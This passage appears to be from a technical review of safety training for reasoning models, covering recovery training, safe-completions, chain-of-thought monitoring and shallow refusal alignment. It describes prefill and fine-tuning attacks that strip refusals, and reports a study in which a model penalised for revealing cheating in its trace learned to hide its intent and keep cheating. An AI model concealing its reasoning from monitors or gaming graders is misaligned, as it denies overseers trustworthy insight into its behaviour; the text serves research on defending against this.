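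A trace goes the wrong way when it heads towards complying with a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. To get the first kind, Peng and colleagues had the DeepSeek 7B distillation write five traces for each harmful prompt and kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe. To get the second kind, they trained a copy of the same model to be overcautious and collected the traces in which its reasoning led to a refusal.

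During training, half of these safety prompts come with the first 500 words of such a trace. For each prompt, the model continues the trace and writes a final response 16 times. The reward R depends only on the prompt and the final response. If the prompt is harmful, the reward is based on a safety classifier's score. If it is harmless, a language model gives 1 point when the response helps, 0 when it refuses and 0.5 when that is unclear. Following the supplied reasoning tends to earn a low reward in both cases, and so does always refusing or always complying.

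RECAP takes its objective from DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise:

J(θ) = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ min( rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) × Aᵢ ) ]

where Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) ÷ (standard deviation of R).

Here i runs over the 16 attempts and t over the tokens in each. The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better attempt i did than the others on the same prompt. The ratio rᵢₜ is a token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. Clipping this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28 removes the incentive for any larger change in one step. When the prompt comes with supplied reasoning, t starts at the first token after that reasoning, and N counts only the tokens from there on.

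Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in its better attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in its worse ones. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts recover and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 follow the bad start and earn 0. The advantage is then about +1.7 for each recovery and −0.6 for each failure. Every token in a recovery gets the same advantage, including the sentence where the model changes course, so nobody has to label that sentence. If all 16 attempts fail, or all do well, the algorithm has no better and worse attempts to compare, so it drops the prompt.

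Excluding the supplied tokens from the loss, like excluding the unsafe prefix from the RESET loss, lets the model learn to respond to flawed reasoning without learning to write it.

### What recovery training added

The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems never came with supplied reasoning. The fairest comparison is with plain DAPO on the same data. The table gives scores for the original model, then after DAPO, then after RECAP. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart.

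| Test | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 57.8% → 96.8% → 99.7% | 68.7% → 99.0% → 99.0% |
| StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning supplied, safe | 45.1% → 79.2% → 98.7% | 49.2% → 80.5% → 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 24.4% → 72.9% → 88.8% | 34.4% → 77.6% → 91.7% |
| Fortress, safe | 60.8% → 68.9% → 86.8% | 57.9% → 67.9% → 80.2% |
| XSTest, helpful | 90.4% → 78.0% → 91.9% | 96.0% → 96.8% → 96.8% |
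| Fortress (harmless), helpful | 90.0% → 82.8% → 91.8% | 95.0% → 95.0% → 97.6% |

Peng and colleagues summarise RECAP's gains over DAPO as 12.3% on direct harm, 21.0% on jailbreaks (disguised or adversarial requests) and 7.8% in helpfulness on over-refusal tests. These are relative increases, equivalent to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. The direct-harm figure depends almost entirely on the test with supplied reasoning, which resembles RECAP's training. On plain StrongREJECT, the 8B model gained 2.9 points and the 14B model gained nothing, because DAPO had already produced most of the improvement.

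The jailbreak gains are better evidence for recovery because those tests supplied no reasoning. On WildJailbreak, RECAP left attack success at about 8% and 11%, compared with 14.0–24.8% for the six PreSafe models. But the two studies used different judges, and PreSafe used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the gap may have little to do with when the models decide. RECAP's advantage over DAPO held up under human scoring. On 250 shared responses, three human annotators judged 92.8% safe for RECAP and 82.0% for DAPO, and the rates from three automatic judges were within about a percentage point of these.

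RECAP also avoided the usual increase in needless refusals. Plain DAPO made the 8B model noticeably less helpful on XSTest, while RECAP left it slightly more helpful than it was originally. This is probably because RECAP gives the model practice at dropping unnecessary caution, which neither RESET nor Any-Depth Alignment does. Mathematics scores held up, and total output was about as long as with DAPO.

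Peng and colleagues tested whether the flawed reasoning was responsible by supplying safe reasoning for harmful prompts instead. The model did worse than with plain DAPO, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. Supplying flawed reasoning for every harmful prompt also lowered safety, because the model never practised starting safely on its own. Recovery training therefore works best alongside practice at good first decisions. *Self-ReSET* (2026) also trains recovery, and reports a case in which the trained model never entered unsafe reasoning, although the original model had complied from the first token. *STAR-S* (2026) adds a hint that the request is harmful when the model fails to correct itself.

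The trained models do reconsider more often. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of RECAP's traces contained some self-reflection, compared with 43.9% of DAPO's. But mid-trace recovery can't explain all of their refusals. One attack replaced the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to go straight to its final response. The 8B RECAP model still responded safely in 98.1% of cases, and the 14B model in 96.5%. Neither model had a chance to correct the trace, so they must have refused in the response itself.

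Peng and colleagues also trained the 8B model to use a RESET token. It gave safe responses to 84.4% of StrongREJECT requests and 74.0% of WildJailbreak requests, both well below RECAP's scores. The RESET training used supervised training and DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether the token or the type of training made the difference.

### Visible and hidden text

Recovery works only if the harmful text can be removed before the user reads it. In the RESET design, the software removes the abandoned draft when the response is complete. This works if the provider sends nothing until then, but if it streams the response, the user may already have read the draft. Any-Depth Alignment has the same problem because the model can write harmful tokens between checks.

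Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest holding back a small buffer of recent tokens. This delays the text and hides only the tokens still in the buffer. At 100 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer delays the response by half a second. If the model then withdraws a 200-token passage, the user has already seen 150 tokens of it. That may be acceptable for rude remarks, but the first 150 tokens of instructions that could help someone build a weapon may be too many, and the provider has to choose between a longer delay and stopping earlier.

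A model can reverse its decision in a hidden trace without the user seeing it, so the trace is the natural place to recover. This is why RECAP's results matter more for reasoning models than those of the earlier methods. Recovery can come late. In the test with supplied unsafe reasoning, the first self-reflection came in the opening quarter of the model's own trace in 31.1% of cases and in the final quarter in 12.0%. Because RECAP rewards only the final response, its training does not discourage the model from drafting harmful material before it recovers. If the trace is visible, the user may see that material.

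Hidden text also continues to affect the model, because none of these methods erases an abandoned draft from the context. The 200-word test shows how strongly earlier reasoning can steer what follows. A well-trained model may use the draft to see what to avoid, but a weaker one may continue it.

Recovery is further limited when models use tools, since some can run code or call other software partway through a trace. If a model sends an email and then decides that the request was harmful, dropping the reasoning does not unsend the email. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest running a safety check just before each action, which would put the decision at the last point where stopping still helps.

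## The case for judging the final output

Unless a model can act through tools, a harmful request does damage only through the response the user receives. Supporters of judging the final response therefore want developers to train and test models mainly on that text. This approach avoids much of the guessing about a user's intent. For example, a list of household cleaners that are dangerous to mix, without amounts, is reasonably safe whoever reads it, so the decision to provide it doesn't have to depend on who is asking.

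Judging the response also leaves room for partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes safe-completions, an OpenAI training method based on this idea.

### A question about fireworks

Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework charge from a distance, which could come from someone preparing a display or someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained either to comply or to refuse, treated one version of the request as a technical exercise and gave full calculations. It refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Its decision depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous both times.

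GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, withheld the figures even when the wording was innocent. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter summary of the same work, presents this as high-level guidance. A licensed technician who needed the figures might call it a refusal, and GPT-5 concluded in its trace that it must "refuse politely". The example includes GPT-5's reply to only one of the two wordings, so it doesn't show that the model treats them alike.

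OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match the new training. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed, targeted guidance. The prompt still matters when a user states a clear intention to cause harm. The model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

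### Rewarding help only when it is safe

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which two reward models score each response between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by offering useful alternatives. The reward is their product:

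r = h × s

The scores below are invented to show the effect of multiplying.

| Response to the fireworks request | h | s | h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Useful overview with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

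With an average, a dangerous answer would score almost as high as a flat refusal. With a product, it scores zero, and the model scores highest by giving the most useful response that stays within the policy. But the last row shows that a small violation can still raise the score if it makes the response useful enough.

### What OpenAI's comparisons found

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. This second comparison shows how the method performs in real products, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to safe-completions alone.

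The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. A reasoning model marked every response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

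Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point in the controlled experiment. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score 3. The scale therefore favours the behaviour that the training rewards.

As a more independent check, three to five human reviewers compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

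| Human judgement | Controlled experiment, refusal training → safe-completions | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

The safety gains are modest, but the reviewers clearly found the newer responses more useful. The share of responses they rated plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

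The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. A reward that allows small violations in a useful answer could produce such failures.

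OpenAI used safe-completions in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, and later models probably still use them. The introduction to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series, without naming the method. This is weaker evidence that the newer GPT-6 models use safe-completions.

### Reasoning over a written policy

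Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for o1 and o3. It teaches a model the safety policy itself, so the model can reason about the rules before it answers.

To make the training examples, researchers add the relevant part of the policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They save the resulting trace and answer, and a judge model with access to the policy removes examples with unsafe answers. The new model then trains on the original prompt, without the policy, followed by the saved trace and answer, so it learns to recall the rules when the prompt doesn't include them.

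*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gives the instructions for a version of deliberative alignment that uses Alibaba's Qwen. The model must check its proposed answer for compliance, correctness and helpfulness, citing the relevant parts of the policy. It then decides whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. Although this happens in the trace, the model is judging an answer it might give.

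In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, both reward models in safe-completions take only the prompt and the final response as input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, also describe the reinforcement learning in deliberative alignment as rewarding final answers that follow the policy.

The two training stages treat the trace differently. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate the saved traces, which directly shapes its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues say the judge at this stage filters out unsafe answers, but they don't specify whether it also reads the traces. During reinforcement learning, the reward models don't receive the trace, so the model isn't penalized for harmful reasoning if its response is good.

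### Why leave the trace unpunished?

The main reason to judge the final output rather than the trace is to keep the trace honest, so that people can use it to find out what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when training rewards only results, a trace can contain things that a response would be penalised for, such as an intention to cheat. An automated monitor can then look for them. If developers also penalise bad thoughts in the trace, the model may stop having them, or it may stop writing them down and still act on them, and a clean trace would not show which had happened.

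Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran the experiment behind this concern. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and often wrote its plan in the trace. A second model read the traces, and the researchers penalised the first model when its trace revealed cheating. This helped at first, but with enough training the model hid its intent and still cheated at a significant rate.

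That is good evidence that penalties can produce concealment, but it concerns cheating rather than refusals. A model that drafts dangerous instructions at a user's request isn't necessarily hiding a plan of its own, and penalizing the dangerous details might do less damage than penalizing stated intentions. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising the trace could make models reason more safely, and call for research on the trade-off.

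Later findings about monitoring reasoning traces have been fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost all of 24 environments, monitors that read traces worked much better than those that read only actions and outputs. Monitoring did not become materially harder over two large reinforcement learning runs, although two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* adds that current models are poor at controlling what they write in their traces, which should make deliberate concealment harder.

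Developers have also broken the rule by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its automated graders had received traces during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an outside view in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts. Similar accidents at Anthropic exposed traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

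OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores from its graders, and its measure of how easily the models could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, but explained how both tests could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

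According to the review, training on outputs can also affect the trace. A model that learns to sound harmless in its responses may start to sound harmless in its reasoning too. Judging only the response therefore removes the direct pressure on the trace but leaves some indirect pressure.

### Drafting an answer and checking it

A model can also judge its own output before the user sees it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to do this with a method called Answer-Then-Check. In its trace, the model writes a one- to five-sentence summary of the answer it would give, then checks the summary against a safety policy. It then writes the full answer or a refusal, and the software hides everything before that. Like backtracking, this method relies on harmful content being easier to recognise once it is partly written.

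The researchers built about 80,000 training examples. They used an uncensored model to draft harmful answers because most ordinary models refuse to. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two chat models without long reasoning traces. The table gives Llama's results. Attack success is averaged over StrongREJECT's plain requests and seven kinds of disguised request, and over-refusal is measured on XSTest.

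| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 6.4% |
| Original with a separate output filter | 21.9% | 6.4% |
| Answer-Then-Check, supervised training | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Llama Guard, the classifier that judged these responses, also supplied the safety reward in the reinforcement learning, which could inflate the scores in the last row. But two other judges gave that version average safety scores of 98.3% and 99.6%, so most of the improvement appears real.

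It is less clear how much the draft itself contributes. Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about the policy without drafting an answer first. The two attacks they used for this comparison succeeded 10.0% of the time against that model and 6.7% of the time against the supervised Answer-Then-Check model. Both models refused 2.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. Most of the benefit may come from training a model to reason about safety, with or without a draft.

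A model that checks its own draft can do more than block it. Cao and colleagues included 524 training examples on self-harm, where a flat refusal may leave someone without support. Two judge models preferred the trained models' responses to flat refusals in 88–95% of comparisons, and to the original models' filtered responses in 70–83%.

The checks make the model somewhat slower and less capable on ordinary questions. With them, Qwen took 77 seconds instead of 58 on a set of mathematics problems, though a version that skips the check on ordinary questions took 62. On harmful requests, the trained model was much faster because the original wrote long harmful answers. Average scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by two to four points.

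The draft may itself be harmful, which matters if anyone can read it. The reinforcement learning version addresses this by rewarding a safe draft as well as a safe final answer. This makes the trace safer to show, but the trace is no longer left unjudged. It also weakens the original argument for drafting, because a model that has learned not to write a harmful draft must recognise the harm before or while writing it, which leaves less harm to detect in the check that follows.

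### Learning to verify

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that models can learn to give safe answers without learning to recognise them. They asked three distilled DeepSeek models to judge whether answers were safe. The 14B model had an F1 score of 71.1% before safety training. Fine-tuning it on STAR-1, a set of examples of reasoning over safety rules, lowered the score to 53.9%, which was worse than guessing.

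SInternal, a method published in May 2026, trains a model only to verify whether its own answers are safe. The model first answers harmful and harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 then reviews the answers against a written list of safety concerns, explains any problem and gives a verdict. The model trains on about 6,000 of these reviews, with no examples of how to refuse. The 14B model's verification score rose to 89.3%.

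Learning to verify also made the models' own answers safer.

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success, before → after | XSTest over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 56.0% → 21.6% | 9.2% → 10.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 48.4% → 13.6% | 4.0% → 8.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 44.4% → 6.8% | 4.4% → 2.0% |

Training on the explanations as well as the verdicts mattered. With the verdicts alone, WildJailbreak attacks on the 14B model succeeded 22.4% of the time. Further reinforcement learning lowered the success rate to between 0.4% and 3.2% for the three models. But an attack that misleads a model with reasoning in favour of complying still succeeded 38% to 64% of the time.

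In a separate analysis of disguised requests, the training raised the share of traces with a safety check from 16.0% to 50.4%, and nearly all the responses that followed a check were safe. The published figures imply that the safe share also rose among responses without a visible check, from about 17% to 58%. So the training did more than make models check their answers, and the model seems to have learned something about harm that it can use without writing it down.

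### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

The most serious objection to judging only the response is that a safe answer can follow an unsafe trace, which is also an argument for refusing early. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a picture of a locked electrical box, reasoned through how to get past the lock, and then advised the user to call a professional. A judge that reads only the question and the answer would judge this exchange safe.

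*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* measures how often this kind of mismatch occurs. A judge model checks each trace for a sentence that identifies the harm as a reason to refuse, stop or suggest something safer. A trace counts as safe if it has such a sentence, or if a second model classifies the whole trace as safe. The table gives results on StrongREJECT, first with plain requests and then with an attacker supplying the start of the trace.

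| Model | Traces that recognise and act on the harm | Safe responses | Trace and response disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 89.1% → 52.1% | 99.4% → 97.4% | 5.8% → 37.4% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 49.8% → 39.3% | 53.0% → 50.2% | 23.6% → 28.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 53.4% | 99.4% → 87.9% | 2.6% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen2 14B | 65.8% → 32.9% | 61.0% → 53.7% | 26.2% → 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% → 97.8% | 100% → 98.7% | 0.0% → 1.6% |

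Under attack, almost all of Gemma's responses are safe, but more than a third of its traces don't match them. The mismatch can also go the other way. On plain requests, the DeepSeek 14B model recognised the harm in its trace more often than it gave a safe response, so it sometimes reasoned towards refusing and then complied. Checking only the trace would miss those unsafe responses.

gpt-oss-20b had almost no mismatches, although OpenAI did not train directly on the content of its traces. A developer can apparently get clean traces without penalising dirty ones, at least in a model with thorough safety training.

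The alternative is to reward the trace. The same work introduces SARA, which changes the reward for harmful prompts to:

R = ½ × (trace safety × early recognition) + ½ × response safety

The early recognition score is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the one in which the model first recognises and acts on the harm. If the model does this in the sixth of 20 sentences, the score is 0.75. A model that never recognises the harm can still earn half the reward for a safe response.

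Rewarding good reasoning is a poor substitute for rewarding a good response. When an attacker supplied the start of the trace, Qwen3 8B recognised the harm in 75.1% of traces with SARA, compared with 57.8% with RECAP, which rewards only the response. But attack success was also higher with SARA, at 2.6% compared with 0.6% in that setting, and 4.6% compared with 1.2% on 500 harmful requests without supplied reasoning. Rewarding early recognition alone resulted in 12.6% attack success on those 500 requests.

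SARA's traces may be cleaner partly because the model learned to write sentences that the judge scores well, since training and evaluation use the same kind of sentence-level judge. Baker and colleagues warned about this problem, and the test can't rule it out. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead scores whether the answer follows from the trace. This could discourage a model from reasoning one way and answering another, but a harmful answer that follows from a harmful trace would also be consistent, so safety needs a separate score.

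Traces are also harder to judge than responses. *TRACE* tested 18 safety classifiers on 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and response. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best on traces, had an F1 score of 84.3% on them and 86.1% on responses. WildGuard, another widely used classifier, scored 59.6% and 69.9%. Most of the classifiers did best on prompts, but the harmless prompts came from ordinary conversations and the harmful ones from a collection built for safety tests, so the two were probably easy to tell apart.

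A classifier trained on reasoning traces can help detect harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues trained one on nearly 10,000 examples, each containing a question (often with an image), a trace and an answer. It reached an F1 score of 93.1% on their own test set. A provider could use such a classifier to withhold harmful traces from users without using the classifier to train the model. This would protect users and avoid direct pressure on the model's reasoning.

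This is harder for open models, because whoever runs one can read everything it writes. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing traces to users, since this could pressure developers to train the traces to "look safe". A company that hides its traces can leave harmful drafts unpunished, but one that releases an open model may have to choose between making the traces safe to read and keeping them accurate about what the model is doing.

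## Whether a refusal fixed in the first few tokens holds

PreSafe makes the whole decision at the start of the output, so its value depends on whether a refusal that starts there lasts to the end. Most of the evidence comes from chat models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the founding account in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and coined the term "shallow safety alignment" for what they found.

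### How much the opening does

The main test set was HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The safety-trained Llama opened its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" for 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of refusal openings by themselves on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They prefilled each answer with a refusal opening and let the model write the rest. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

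| Model | Base, no opening supplied | Base, best refusal opening | Base, other refusal openings | Safety-trained, no opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% | 5.4–16.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% | 2.7–14.1% | 2.1% |

The best opening was "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary writing, people rarely decline a request and then help anyway, and a base model has already learned this. Training could therefore make a model look almost perfectly safe by changing only the first few words of its responses.

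### Comparing two models token by token

To check whether safety training really works this way, Qi and colleagues measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions differ from the base model's at each position in an answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the trained model's probability for each possible next token v, and Q is the base model's, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) ÷ Q(v)), summed over v.

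Suppose the token after "I" must be either "cannot" or "can". The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. Fifty tokens later, the trained model might give two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while the base model gives each 0.5. The divergence there is only 0.005, and it would be zero if the models agreed exactly.

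Qi and colleagues paired each HEx-PHI instruction with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 without its safeguards, then computed the divergence at each token of the answer. It was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards in both model families. Once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model predicts much the same next words as the base model.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later on, so training had some effect at the later positions too. They also tested whether the remaining similarity to the base model does harm. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained one did. With four tokens of a harmful answer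 supplied, attack success fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most capability scores moved by a point or two. This is good evidence that the similarity matters, although many of the tokens were punctuation and formatting. The method also requires running both models at once.

### How the refusal gives way

If the refusal depends on the opening, replacing the opening should remove it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama's compliance rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) still found this weakness in all 50 open models they tested in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Certain reasoning models were somewhat more resistant, but larger models generally were not.

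Further training can permanently remove the refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens produced the largest gradients, so the model's predictions for those tokens changed the most. Harmless training data can have a similar but milder effect. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 23.4% for Llama but barely changed for Gemma.

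### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Training can bring this product to zero by making only the first factor zero. If the second factor stays at one, the model never starts a harmful answer by itself but would finish any that someone else started.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens. In supervised training, the model copies example responses, and people don't naturally write a response that begins to help with a crime and then declines. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no penalty for how it would continue a harmful opening, because it almost never produces one.

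Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that the usual training methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. The easiest way for it to learn to refuse while staying close to that point is to change a few tokens that steer all the rest. Every refusal they collected from Llama-2-7B-Chat on a sample of harmful requests began with the same token, "I". Their defence therefore forces every answer to begin with a token that the model's refusals usually begin with. The model can still help, because a helpful answer can also begin with "I".

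### Two repairs

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the refusal deeper into the answer with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text is incoherent by design, because it breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama further with the loss

L = 0.2 × E[−log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(usual answer | harmless request)]

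In half of the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term kept the model's answers to everyday instructions unchanged. The harmful part needed only 256 examples.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
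| Automatically optimised prompts (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows closely match the training, so large gains are expected there. The last two are more informative because those attacks supply none of the answer, and the optimised prompts worked about half as often as before. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. On general instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test contains few questions that sound harmful, so it is a poor measure of over-refusal. Methods such as RESET have since adopted the idea, and Any-Depth Alignment pursues the same goal without retraining.

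Recovery training did not stop anyone from fine-tuning the safety away with harmful data. For that problem, Qi and colleagues proposed a second repair, which holds the first few tokens in place during later fine-tuning. Their loss gives each token a weight relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

w = 2 × σ(−β × ln(p_new ÷ p_original))

Here p_new and p_original are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the training token, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1, so the token trains normally. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, w falls to 0.02 if β is 2, which almost stops further change, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

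| Fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The constraint usually lowered task scores only slightly. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, on which Llama scored 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. Llama had scored 25.5% before fine-tuning, so it lost about a quarter of the improvement. Gemma lost none. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method, because the company chooses the loss. The method does not protect an open model, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune it with an ordinary loss.

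The two repairs treat the opening quite differently. Recovery training makes it matter less, while the constraint accepts that it matters and protects it.

### Two theories from 2026

Training on a complete refusal, which may run to hundreds of tokens, shapes the first few tokens but not the later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it, so there is little left for training to change.

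In supervised training, the training signal on the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.99, the signal is 95 times as strong for the first word. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model is nearly certain of every token beyond some point, both supervised training and DPO leave the model almost unchanged from there on.

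Real models only partly meet that condition. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next word rose sharply over the first few tokens and then settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues reasonably reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work. But a push of 0.5 isn't close to zero, so the theorem explains a tendency without showing that all such training must be shallow.

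Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion for training that scores the whole response for harm. Let hₜ be the expected harm once the model has written t tokens, averaged over the ways it might continue. The contribution of token t to the gradient is

Gₜ = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens))]

where the second term is the direction in which the weights must move to make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is zero if every choice of the next token leaves the expected harm the same. After a firm refusal, the expected harm may be close to 0 whatever word comes next, and well into a harmful answer it may be close to 1. Young calls the point after which nothing changes the outcome the harm horizon. Tokens beyond it contribute no gradient, however long the training lasts.

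The cure that follows from this is to add a penalty for failing to recover from supplied harmful text, which is roughly what recovery examples do. Beyond the horizon, the best response to the penalty has a simple form:

P(recover) = σ(logit(p₀) + β)

where p₀ is the base model's chance of turning back at that token, logit(p₀) is ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)), and β is the strength of the penalty. A base model with a 1% chance of turning back would reach about 60% with β at 5.

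Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, but the zero gradient does not fully support this. All positions in a real model share weights, so an update from the early tokens alone can also change what the model does later.

### Refusals lost partway through

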